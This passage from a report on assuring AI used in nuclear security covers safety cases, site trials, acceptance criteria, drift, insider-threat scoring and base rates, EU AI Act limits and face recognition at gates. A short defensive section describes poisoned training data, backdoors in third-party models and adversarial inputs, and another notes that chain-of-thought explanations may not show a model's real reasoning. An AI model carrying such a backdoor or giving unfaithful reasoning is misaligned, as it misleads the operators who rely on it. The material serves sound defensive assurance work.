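The last row guards against overstatement in the other four. A regulator who knows that nobody tested one container type at night can ask for more trials or forbid that use. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assurance for AI ethics, calls missing evidence and faulty logic in a case "assurance weakeners". It also recommends updating a case as the data and the system's performance change.

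Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) notes that many organisations have published principles such as transparency and human oversight, but very little on how to apply them to a real system. The consultancy proposes breaking each principle into claims and sub-claims, then working out what evidence would support each one. General principles are less useful without this step, and even a system that met all of them might not be safe.

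The same document grades failures by how easily people or simple monitors can detect them. A failure with a significant effect on safety is a medium risk if someone would notice it and a high risk if nobody would. Adelard designed this scheme for plant control systems, but it suits the store well because the guard sees every false alarm the same day, while a miss stays hidden until the stock check. The argument therefore needs much stronger evidence about misses than about false alarms.

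The University of York has published a method for building such cases, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers produce an argument and evidence at each stage, from defining the system's role, through requirements, data, training and testing, to deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to software that learns by trial and error, and states that a safety argument is meaningful only in the context of the wider system and where it operates. A claim about the store software therefore cannot be assumed to hold if the software is moved to another building.

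Recent work with AMLAS and similar methods is mostly about vehicles. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) gives examples such as software that predicts the paths of other road users and an emergency brake for pedestrians. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes similar argument patterns for an object detector. An attacker at a nuclear site, unlike a pedestrian, may study the system's weaknesses, so the site would have to add its own argument about deliberate attack.

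AMLAS also has practical limits. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises its focus on the development stage, its reliance on manual work and the cost of producing the evidence. ONR considered the method in its workshops and concluded that, in the near term, evidence will probably have to be defined separately for each application, in proportion to the risk.

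### Independent data and a trial on site

Developers commonly train a model on most of a data collection and test it on the rest. This shows whether the model has learned the patterns in the collection, but it cannot reveal a flaw that runs through the whole collection. Adelard gives the example of medical software that learns to recognise a hospital's name on an X-ray because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. The name would help just as much in the test data, so the software would score well and then fail elsewhere.

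For the store, independent test data would mean clips of different people, recorded on different days, and chosen and labelled by someone outside the development team. The developers should not see these clips. If the developers retrain the model on a clip it missed, that clip is no longer test data, and the site needs a new set of clips to measure the improvement.

The test set also has to contain ordinary scenes. The weld software in ONR's workshops was trained and tested only on pictures of defects. Such a test can measure how many defects the software misses, but not how many good welds it would reject.

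Suppliers' figures need similar care, because suppliers can report different measures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that the software flags. Plain accuracy can be very misleading. In a set of 10,000 clips with ten removals, software that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

The next step is a trial on site, during which the facility still relies on the old method. Suppose that guards watching the screens record 40 removals, the software flags 45, and 36 are on both lists. The software has missed four of the 40 that the guards saw, or 10%. The two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many removals both missed. If the guards and the software miss things independently, the estimated total is 40 × 45 / 36 = 50. Together they found 49, so about one removal went undetected.

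However, if both tend to miss removals in the same dim corner, the true number could be much higher, and the lists would not show it. Staged removals are therefore still necessary, because the tester knows exactly how many took place.

The old method may turn out to be better. In another case from ONR's workshops, companies wanted AI to identify items during the sorting of radioactive waste. The software detected about 80% of them, while the manual process had no cases of waste going to the wrong place. The companies' aim was to sort faster without losing accuracy, and a conventional gamma detector would check the items that the AI picked out. (On that description, an item that the AI overlooks would need some other check.)

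Introducing a system gradually can help when little is known about its reliability. ONR suggests stricter controls in early operation, which the operator can relax as evidence accumulates. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) had already recommended introducing AI in phases. In the store, the guards could keep watching the screens for the first year. This would produce good evidence on false alarms, since every day without a theft tests for them, but hardly any on whether the system detects theft.

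### What counts as passing

The site should set its acceptance criteria before the trial. These would include the highest tolerable miss rate, the number of false alarms the guards can handle, the conditions to test and who decides when a result is unclear. Without such criteria, people will be strongly tempted to keep testing until something passes. A tool that misses 10% of removals has about a 5% chance of completing a 29-trial test without a miss. If the supplier can run the test ten times with fresh trials, the chance of at least one run without a miss is about 38%.

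No single standard of reliability applies to every system. Adelard concludes that, except in the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. But British law requires an operator to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, not to eliminate them, and AI may be acceptable if it removes more risk than it adds. A 5% miss rate might be an improvement in a store where nobody watches the screens at night, but it would be hard to defend if the software replaced a cheap shelf sensor that worked better.

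### After the system goes live

The evidence starts to go out of date once the software is in use, because new data can differ from the data the model was built on. This difference is called distribution shift. In the store, it could come from a new lamp, winter clothing or a camera knocked slightly out of line.

A site can check for a rise in the miss rate by staging a removal every week. This measures misses directly, but slowly. If the rate rose from 1% to 10%, the site would need 29 weekly trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. The site can get a faster warning by monitoring the inputs, such as the brightness of the picture, the camera's position and the number of people in view, and investigating when they move outside the tested range. A change in the number of flags can also be a warning, although it may only mean that staff are moving more containers.

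Adelard advises against relying on the confidence scores that many models attach to their outputs, because there is little evidence that these scores match the probability of being right. This advice would rule out using a falling score as the alarm.

When something changes, the site has to decide how much to retest. Adelard says that any change to the training data, algorithm or process is likely to require complete validation of the new model. Even presenting the same data in a different order can significantly alter the result. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends an impact assessment to decide.

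The two positions are compatible if the site separates changes to the model from changes around it. A retrained model should go through the full test again, because correcting one error can create others anywhere. A replacement camera doesn't change the model but may produce different pictures, so the site should repeat the staged removals with that camera. If the process changes, for example because containers now leave on trolleys, the old evidence no longer supports the claim and the site needs new trials. A change to the format of the guards' weekly report might need only a brief check.

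All this costs money for as long as the system runs. Adelard advises considering that cost during development, because some systems may be practical only where updates are rare and the surroundings hardly change.

### Testing against someone who adapts

An insider can choose the conditions in which the software performs worst, so a good average offers little protection, as with the T-shirt that defeated YOLOv2. The site should therefore set a minimum performance level for each important condition as well as overall. The amount of testing then grows quickly, and 59 clean trials in each of 20 combinations of lighting, position and container type would take 1,180 staged removals.

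Adversarial testing, in which an authorised team tries to defeat the system, is a more efficient way to search for weak points. The team should know as much about the system as an insider would, and the site should restrict access to its report. Any successful attempt reveals a defect to fix. If the team fails, the site knows only that this team did not defeat the system in the time it had. The site cannot estimate a miss rate from that result, because the team did not choose its attempts at random.

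The 2021 study for ONR treats fragility as a general feature of machine learning. A slight change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the output. The attacks it discusses that exploit this are complex and require direct access to the model and the platform it runs on. A site can therefore make them harder by limiting and recording who can query the model, and by protecting the cameras and their connections to the software.

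Corrupted training data is harder to detect after training, since the model may behave normally in nearly every test. The site or its supplier should record where each dataset came from, restrict who can alter it, and examine it for anything unexpected before training. According to the study, outsiders can extract sensitive personal data from a model's outputs, so a model trained on footage of a nuclear store should probably have the same protection as the footage.

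Most developers start from a model that another company trained. Adelard notes that such models often come without a clear history of their code or data and may contain backdoors, which make them behave wrongly in specific circumstances. Tests will miss a backdoor if no trial includes the circumstances that trigger it. Protection therefore has to start with the choice of supplier, and the 2021 study also recommends further training on private data and diverse protections around the model.

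Suppliers may refuse to disclose what they regard as intellectual property. ONR therefore advises operators to agree on arrangements for evidence and updates with suppliers early on. The operator remains legally accountable whatever the contract contains, so it needs enough in-house expertise to judge what it is buying.

A security update may invalidate the evidence gathered on the old version, but waiting for new tests before installing it leaves the vulnerability open. The operator should agree in advance which fixes can be installed immediately and what will replace the software until testing is finished.

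### Explanations or tests of the output?

Since testing is so limited, some people would prefer models whose reasoning a person can follow. Under British safety principles, operators should understand the hazards on their sites. The 2021 study for ONR distinguishes understanding why an AI system made a particular decision from understanding the system well enough to predict what it will do with a new input. In the study's assessment, neither was feasible for most commercial AI products at the time.

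An explanation can reveal that a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If the medical software highlighted the hospital's name, a doctor would see the problem at once, even though the software would get excellent results in a test on similar X-rays. In the store, a box around whatever the software flagged as a moving container would help the guard quickly dismiss a shadow. Some simpler models, such as decision trees, also let engineers see how the software will treat different inputs, though they may perform less well.

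But an explanation can be convincing without being true. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In its route map, Adelard asks how far these steps show the real basis for a decision, but leaves the question for research. For high-stakes decisions, RegLab's participants also wanted more than an explanation.

Testing the output avoids this problem because the tester compares the result with what happened. It works best for software with one narrow task. ONR notes that a person can validate a result more easily when software looks for a defect in an X-ray than when a generative model serves many purposes. Tests can also measure misses, for which explanations are almost no help. When the store software fails to flag a clip, the guard has nothing to question.

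For the store, the claim about missed detections therefore has to rest on tests of the system's output. An explanation that looks wrong is a good reason to investigate, but testers should not run fewer trials because an explanation looks right. Explanations matter more in vetting, because an applicant who appeals needs to know which record or event counted against her, however well the tool scored in tests.

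## What must be in place before AI judges the behaviour or trustworthiness of staff?

Nuclear sites already judge the trustworthiness of their staff, using procedures that give employees some protection against mistaken judgements. An AI system would have to fit into those procedures.

### What sites do already

In the United States, people need authorisation to enter the protected areas of a nuclear power plant without an escort. NRC's *Access Authorization* lists checks of the applicant's military, criminal, credit and education history, interviews with references, drug and alcohol screening, and psychological screening. A supervisor trained to notice changes in behaviour then observes the employee, who can also face random drug tests. The legal basis, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations), requires an operator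 that refuses or withdraws access to tell the person why, accept further information from them and offer an impartial internal review.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has a stricter programme for jobs that involve nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires a supervisory review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. Someone who loses certification can request a hearing before an administrative judge, and a DOE Under Secretary makes the final decision.

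The DOE programme also separates protecting the site from judging the employee. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability has to take that person off sensitive work immediately. Under the rules, this removal is a precaution and not in itself a reason to stop the person's pay.

Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control, leaves more to employers. De Laet, in *Aftercare for internal and external staff*, describes screening as a snapshot and recommends that employers keep checking a person's reliability throughout employment, with an effort that depends on the person's access, authority and knowledge. Possible warning signs include conflict, financial problems, social isolation and drug or alcohol abuse. But a change in behaviour does not prove bad intent, and De Laet wants colleagues to report it partly so that the person can get help. She also advises employers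 to define the relevant behaviours clearly and consult worker representatives before introducing measures.

The American rules may soon change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would drop the periodic credit re-check but keep the one at hiring. Supervisors who see an employee often enough to form a reasonable opinion would no longer have to write an annual review. Operators would audit their own access programmes every 36 months instead of every 24, and keep records for three years instead of five. Plants that can show that attackers have no achievable way to cause serious damage could skip psychological assessments.

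Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the regulator's planning site, gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the package as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken protection against terrorists. DOE's programme faces a different kind of uncertainty. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) gives it an expiry date five years after 13 July 2026, which DOE can extend. (DOE said it would withdraw the measure if it received significant objections by 29 June.)

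The NRC proposes ending credit re-checks because, it says, they have added little value in practice. It believes criminal-history updates and behavioural observation reveal concerns more effectively. A developer who wants AI to score employees' finances continuously would therefore be relying on information that the regulator has found weak even when people review it.

The second would reduce repeat checks for operators that join a government notification service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which automatically reports new criminal activity by enrolled people. Rap Back monitors people continuously without predicting their behaviour. An employer can verify the reported event, and the employee can dispute it if the record belongs to someone else.

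### How the three systems work

A risk-scoring system first converts a person's records into numbers, such as the number of convictions or months of unpaid debt. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is a fact from the records and each *w* is its weight. The developer chooses the weights by fitting the formula to past cases with known outcomes. Baweja and colleagues also list random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks, which can learn more complicated relationships.

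An AI system for judging staff is hard to train because there are few known cases of malicious insiders. A lender eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay and has thousands of cases to use, but a nuclear site may never have had a known malicious insider. The system's developer could use past vetting decisions instead, but the system would then learn to imitate the officers who made them, including their prejudices. It could reproduce their decisions perfectly and still be poor at recognising dangerous people.

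In *Psychosocial-based approach for detecting insider adversary in trustworthiness program* (2024), Mardhi, Antariksawan and colleagues at Indonesia's nuclear agency used a questionnaire to assess whether employees were trustworthy. Supervisors, doctors, managers and trust officials already reviewed staff, but the team considered these reviews slow and highly subjective. They chose characteristics of a trustworthy employee, ranked them by importance, defined each one and collected answers. They expected the results to predict malicious behaviour. Testing this would require comparing the answers with known malicious acts, and someone planning a theft has every reason to answer dishonestly.

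Behaviour observation starts from a baseline, a record of what is normal for a person, a group or a place. Suppose an employee leaves at 17:00 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. A 19:00 departure is four standard deviations later, so a system with a threshold of three will flag it. More advanced systems combine door records, video and computer activity, and measure how far the person's behaviour differs from what a model predicted.

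The result shows that something was unusual, but not why. For example, the employee may have stayed late to repair a pump. An insider who was already stealing when the system learned the baseline will look normal, and one who changes habits slowly may stay below the threshold. Baweja and colleagues also point out that sensors miss things a coworker may know from experience or from knowing the person.

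Impairment detection looks for a temporary condition. A camera can track a guard's eyelids, and software can calculate how much of each minute the eyes are mostly closed. The software compares such signs with examples from people who were rested or tired, sober or intoxicated. Two reviews that Baweja and colleagues cite found wearable and AI-enabled devices a strong option for monitoring fatigue.

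Detecting fatigue or intoxication is much easier to test than the other two tasks. Researchers can keep volunteers awake or give them measured amounts of alcohol and compare the software's output with conventional tests, but they have no equivalent method for disloyalty. Some illnesses produce signs similar to those of fatigue or intoxication, so a test on healthy volunteers will not show how often the system flags an employee with a drooping eyelid or a speech disorder.

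### Two insiders among 5,000 employees

Suppose a site has 5,000 employees, two of whom are malicious. A system that catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people will flag an average of 1.8 insiders and 50 innocent employees. Only about 3.5% of the flags are right:

1.8 / (1.8 + 50) ≈ 0.035

For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%, without any loss in detection.

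These figures describe one round of checks. If a behaviour observation system assesses everyone daily with the same false-alarm rate, it will produce about 50 wrongful flags a day, or 12,500 in 250 working days. At two hours per flag, investigating them would occupy about 12 people full time. If the errors fell at random, 92% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once in that time. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because their work or habits are unusual. This would spare most staff but do much more harm to the few who are flagged repeatedly.

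To produce only one wrongful flag a week, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 25,000 per person per day. A site can check this rate fairly quickly, since it collects 5,000 person-days of data every working day and nearly all of them involve no wrongdoing.

Polygraph screening had the same problem. For *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It calculated the results of screening them with a fairly accurate test at two settings.

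| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to reduce false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 5% |

The second setting spares more than 1,500 innocent people but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee also thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations of a specific incident. It concluded that they were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

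The AI in the example above is far more accurate than the polygraph in this table, but most of its flags are still wrong because insiders are rare. A better algorithm helps only if its false-alarm rate becomes extremely low. This arithmetic supports Baweja and colleagues' refusal to let AI predict insider threats.

This problem is much less damaging to impairment detection, because tiredness is common. If ten of 100 guards starting a night shift are seriously fatigued, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce nine correct flags and four or five wrong ones. Two-thirds of the flags are right, even though the false-alarm rate is five times as high as in the insider example.

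### What the experiments have found

Most published tests of insider detection use computer logs from the CERT dataset. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute produced it by simulating an organisation and inserting scripted attacks, so it contains no real employees or insiders.

In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, some of them at PNNL, trained neural networks to model normal activity in simulated data on 4,000 users, without labels showing which users were malicious. On average, the networks ranked malicious events as more unusual than about 95.5% of activity. That narrows the search considerably, but an analyst who examined everything above that level would still have to look at roughly 180 users each day, and would miss any attack that ranked below it.

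Systems that learn from known attacks can do better. Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood tested several in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020), using a simulated organisation of 2,000 people, 99 of whom were malicious. The best result was 85% of malicious insiders detected, with a false-alarm rate of 0.78%. At those rates, about 85% of the people flagged would be guilty. A supplier could truthfully quote these results to a nuclear site, but with two insiders among 5,000 employees, the same error rates would produce about 39 wrongful flags and fewer than two correct ones, so only about 4% of flags would be right.

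More recent work suggests that the choice of simulator also greatly affects measured performance. In *Chimera* (2025), Yu, Xie and colleagues used language models to play the employees of a technology company, a finance corporation and a medical institution, and included 15 types of insider attack. When they tested existing detection methods on the resulting logs, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data. The drop suggests that some of the earlier success came from patterns peculiar to the older simulator. Because the new data are also simulated, 0.83 is not an estimate of performance at a real site.

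These experiments test only for suspicious computer activity. Judging staff at a nuclear site also involves noticing unusual movements near material and changes in how someone treats colleagues. A good result on computer logs is a reason to try the software on the site's network, but it provides very little support for a general judgement of trustworthiness.

### The case for continuous monitoring

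The best argument for these tools is that people cannot watch everything all the time. A supervisor may know that an employee is angry about a missed promotion, while the IT department sees unusual downloads and the guards see late visits to a storeroom. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, and nobody sees all three. Baweja and colleagues consider AI's ability to monitor continuously and find subtle patterns across several systems an important advantage.

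Suppose, for example, that five signs are each three times as common among malicious insiders as among other employees. If the signs are independent, a malicious insider is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely as another employee to show all five. For an employee at the imagined site who shows them all, the probability of being a malicious insider rises from 0.04% to about 9%. That is high enough to justify a discreet investigation but far too low to justify dismissal.

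The gain from combining signs depends on whether they are independent. A divorce could cause debt, poor sleep and odd working hours, and software that counted these as separate evidence would exaggerate the risk. How the signs are combined also matters. If a system raised an alert whenever any one of 20 independent signs appeared, and each sign had a 1% daily false-alarm rate, it would flag about 18% of innocent staff, or some 900 people, each day.

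Using AI to judge staff also conflicts with privacy, because the benefit comes from joining records. Baweja and colleagues recommend strictly separating health data from personnel records, and material accounts from personnel evaluation. A site that follows this advice loses some ability to find patterns. It could still join door records and computer logs for the few people with access to the most sensitive material, where the possible harm is greatest, and leave out health and family finances.

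### PNNL's checklists

Baweja and colleagues provide a checklist for each use, based on principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table gives their main recommendations for these three systems.

| Principle | Trustworthiness | Behaviour observation | Impairment detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A policy on who may decide, with more documentation for higher scores | Formal procedures for investigating and escalating alerts | Several forms of evidence before any action |
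| Fairness | Standard ways to judge flags in context, including gaps in the records | Several reviewers with diverse backgrounds | Medical professionals consider innocent explanations |
| Privacy | Strict controls on access, use, retention and sharing | Collection of security-relevant behaviour only | Health data kept apart from personnel records |
| Abuse | Access only for those who need it, with audits and training | Protection against the targeting of individuals, with independent oversight | Confirmation by a different method |
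| Explanation | A record of the factors behind each score | A clear line between what someone did and what the algorithm inferred | The signs behind the alert, explained in terms suited to the employee |
| Safety | Other methods of assessment, with more manual review at higher risk | Traditional observation alongside the system, with regular exercises | Graded responses that weigh both kinds of error |
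| Performance | Regular tests with known outcomes | Adjustable sensitivity, recalibrated with experience | Tests in varied lighting, conditions and times of day |

The hardest requirement to meet is testing trustworthiness systems against known outcomes. A site can insert an invented conviction into a test file and check whether the software finds it, but it cannot test an overall score this way. Sites that want help with vetting should therefore choose software that finds specific issues and leave the overall judgement to an officer.

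The three checklists would also protect employees better if they included an appeal. None does, although the American access rules already require a review. Sites in countries without a similar rule are the most likely to overlook appeals.

### From a flag to a decision

A workable procedure starts by banning automatic sanctions. If software flags an employee for unusual entries to a storeroom on three nights, it should not cancel her pass, lower her rating or start disciplinary proceedings. A named reviewer should see what she did, when, and how it differed from the baseline before seeing any overall score.

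In urgent cases the site may have to act before the review is finished. American operators already have to keep people off certain duties if they appear impaired. If an alert indicates that an armed guard is intoxicated, a supervisor can relieve him immediately and arrange a breath test. The DOE rule on temporary removal is a good model because the guard keeps his pay and the removal does not count as a finding against him. The site should decide beforehand whether an alert alone is enough for temporary removal or whether the supervisor must also observe the guard.

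The next requirement is corroboration from an independent source. In the example with 5,000 employees, suppose a second check also catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If its errors are independent of the first system's, both checks would flag about 1.6 insiders and 0.5 innocent employees on average. About 76% of the people flagged by both would be insiders, compared with 3.5% of those flagged by the first check alone. However, requiring both flags would reduce the share of insiders caught from 90% to 81%.

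The improvement disappears if the second check uses the same information as the first. A risk score that includes behaviour alerts cannot corroborate a behaviour alert, and neither can a manager whose only information is the alert. For the storeroom visits, a work order or the shift roster would be independent evidence. So would a colleague's account, if the reviewer asks an open question and does not mention the suspicion.

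If the concern remains, the site should give the employee reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "You entered the store at 23:10 on three dates without a work order" rather than "Your behaviour was anomalous". Some details may have to stay secret, such as the threshold or the position of a hidden sensor, but the site can usually describe the conduct without revealing them. The person who hears an appeal should be able to obtain the original records and should have had no part in the first decision.

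Sites also need to know whether some groups of staff are wrongly flagged more often than others. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 employees work irregular hours and receive 24 of the 50 wrongful flags each day. Their false-alarm rate is 6%, while everyone else's is below 0.6%. The overall rate of 1% would not show this tenfold difference. Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring systems may also mistake cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour for suspicious conduct.

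To test whether the AI makes more errors about some groups of staff than others, the site needs information about health or background that managers should not normally see. An independent reviewer could hold this information and report only the results for each group. Even then, the site could compare only false alarms, because it has too few known insiders to compare how often the AI misses them.

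Finally, the site should limit what it collects and how long it keeps it. Behaviour data gathered for security could easily be used to measure productivity or find out who talks to a union representative, so the site should prohibit such uses and log every search. Deciding how long to keep data is harder. Short retention periods protect privacy, but an employee may need old records for an appeal, and testers need them to investigate errors. One solution is to delete unflagged data quickly and keep the evidence behind a flag until any appeal has ended. The NRC has proposed cutting its retention period from five years to three, which would make it more important for operators to check that their own periods are long enough.

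### What the EU AI Act adds

Where the EU AI Act applies, its ban on inferring workers' emotions does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Act's introductory text gives detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. A fatigue detector at a nuclear site would therefore normally be outside the ban. Intoxication is also better described as a physical state than as an emotion, although the text does not mention it.

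Anger problems are among De Laet's warning signs, and a supervisor may notice them, but an employer cannot simply use a camera that supposedly recognises anger or resentment in employees' faces. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted the ban's safety exception narrowly, so that it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines do not apply the ban to software that infers emotion from the wording of emails, because text is not biometric data.

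The Act also bans using AI to assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban is aimed mainly at policing, and it is uncertain whether it applies to private employers. But a system that used an employee's personality to predict whether they would steal nuclear material would come close to what the ban describes. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

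Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. People subject to decisions with significant effects will be able to request an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on a person. An employer would be unlikely to avoid this restriction by having a manager approve every flag without examining it.

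### Will staff still report concerns?

Monitoring could weaken the human observation on which sites already depend. De Laet wants a "no blame" culture in which employees report changes in colleagues' behaviour and their own problems, and warns against people staying silent because they fear sanctions. She was not writing about AI, but one can plausibly infer that monitoring software could also discourage reporting. An employee with gambling debts may be less willing to tell a supervisor if she thinks the information will raise her risk score, and colleagues may assume that the system will detect any problem without their help.

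Suppose reports from staff would bring half of all malicious insiders to light before they act. The site installs software that detects 30% of insiders independently, but fear of it reduces the share found through reports to 30%. Together, the two methods find 51%:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51

The site has paid for the software and accepted its false alarms to gain one percentage point. If reports stayed at the old level, the total would be 65%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in how staff behave could cancel the benefit of a useful system.

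An employer can check whether reporting falls after the system starts. It can count reports from colleagues and self-reports in each department for a year beforehand, then compare them with later figures. Anonymous surveys can show whether people still feel safe raising a concern. A fall in reports might have an innocent cause, but the employer should investigate it as seriously as a software fault. The employer can also promise that self-reports will go to a person who can offer help and will not count towards a score, although serious threats would still need action.

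Such a promise means the software gets less information. Most sites probably still benefit, because a colleague who explains what has changed in someone's life helps a reviewer far more than another unexplained anomaly does.

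## How should AI that checks identities, papers and people at the gate be tested and supervised?

Identity checks have a right answer, so they are much easier to test than judgements of trustworthiness. At a gate, though, the system has to reach that answer within seconds.

### From a face to a decision

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes how such a check works. He is at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition algorithms from developers around the world. At a gate, the check would have five steps:

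1. **Capture.** An employee presents her badge and a camera photographs her face. A good system asks for another picture if the first is blurred or dark.
2. **Comparison with a trusted record.** Software turns the new picture and an earlier one into two lists of numbers that describe the faces. The earlier picture should come from the site's own database, since a forger could replace the one on the badge.
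3. **Score.** The software calculates how similar the two lists are.
4. **Threshold.** The system compares the score with a limit that the site has chosen.
5. **Decision.** If the score reaches the limit, the turnstile opens. Otherwise the employee tries again or sees a guard.

A false match occurs when pictures of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match when two pictures of the same person fall below it. At a gate, a false match can admit an impostor and a false non-match stops an authorised worker. On a watch list of banned people, a false match instead stops an innocent visitor and a false non-match lets a banned person through.

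Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. NIST measured this trade-off for an iris-recognition algorithm that searched 500,000 enrolled people, in results updated in May 2026. With one eye, the algorithm failed to find 1.2% of enrolled people when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% raised the failures to 11.3%. With both eyes, the same change raised failures only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so capturing more information can let a site use a strict threshold without missing many more enrolled people.

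Setting the match threshold is a matter of security policy, so the site should not simply accept the supplier's default. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that scores are not probabilities of a match and that their scale often changes between versions of the same product. The site therefore has to check the threshold again after each update.

### Error rates in NIST's tests

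More than 350 algorithms have taken part in NIST's tests of one-to-one face comparison, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In an early 2026 update, the algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photos had a false non-match rate of 1.08%, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 11 of every 1,000 genuine attempts.

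An algorithm's version matters as much as its brand. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that an Entrust algorithm rose from 289th to 178th place in another of the tests when the company submitted a new version. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. A purchase contract should therefore name the tested version and allow for replacing it.

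None of these figures predicts the error rate at a particular gate. Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", which he illustrates with a head turned or tilted by no more than about five degrees. Hard hats, safety glasses and low winter sun can all put a picture outside it. Poor pictures cause false non-matches and can also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a different person. He also shows that both error rates rise as the head turns. The system should reject poor pictures without comparing them.

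Error rates also differ between groups of people, and the causes depend on the type of error. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes differences in false non-match rates largely to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera that does not adjust for very tall people. Better lighting and an adjustable camera may solve this. False match rates differ even with excellent photographs, sometimes because a group was under-represented in the training data.

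In one of Grother's examples, an algorithm's threshold was meant to allow about one false match in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 24,000 for some East European pairs and one in 1,550 for some West African pairs. An impostor with a stolen badge from someone of similar background would be about 15 times as likely to pass in the West African case as in the East European one. People don't complain when a stranger passes as them, so the site has to test for this difference, then raise the threshold for everyone or choose another algorithm.

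### One badge or a whole list

A badge reader needs only one comparison, between the person at the gate and the owner of the badge. A gate without badges has to search everyone enrolled. If the false-match rate for one comparison is *f* and the list contains *N* people, the probability that a stranger matches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* when the result is small

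At a false-match rate of one in a million, a stranger has a one-in-200 chance of matching somebody on a list of 5,000 employees. If the system uses badges and compares each face only with the badge owner's record, the stranger would have to steal a badge and would then have a one-in-a-million chance of matching its owner. Some algorithms keep the chance of a false match roughly constant as the list grows, so this calculation can overstate the risk, but a supplier that claims this should demonstrate it on a list of the site's size.

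The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if the impostor did not choose the badge of someone who looks like him. Face recognition has particular trouble with twins. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so a site with 5,000 employees might have 35 of them. A fingerprint or a code would be a sensible addition for the most sensitive rooms.

Watch lists produce regular false alarms even with a strict threshold. Grother imagines a casino with a list of 500 cheats and 10,000 visitors a day. At one false match per million comparisons, the casino would get five false alarms a day. If a real cheat appeared once a year, staff would see more than 1,800 false alarms for each correct one. A nuclear site with the same list and 1,000 visitors a day would get one false alarm every two days. Guards could handle that if they understood that nearly all the alarms would be wrong.

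These false alarms may fall mostly on one group. Grother gives the example of a list with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where the software confuses members of the smaller group 100 times as often. If 1,000 innocent people from each group were searched, about 200 from the smaller group and eight from the larger would match someone on the list. In one test, NIST found that false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women. The list contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

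Some face search tools always return a fixed number of faces, such as the eight most similar, even when the similarity scores are low. If the person is not on the list being searched, all eight are wrong. This design may suit a detective who wants leads, but a vetting officer could wrongly conclude that the first result is the applicant.

### Forged papers and borrowed faces

*Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* (2025), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, warns that generative AI makes it easier to produce false images and documents for a job application. It can also supply answers during a remote interview almost in real time.

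An attacker can hold a photograph or a mask in front of a camera, or feed false video directly into the system. Feeding in false video is easier in a remote check because the applicant controls the camera. A site should therefore repeat the identity check in person, with its own equipment, before it issues a badge. Faces are easy to copy because most people have photographs online. Grother considers fingerprints and irises harder to steal.

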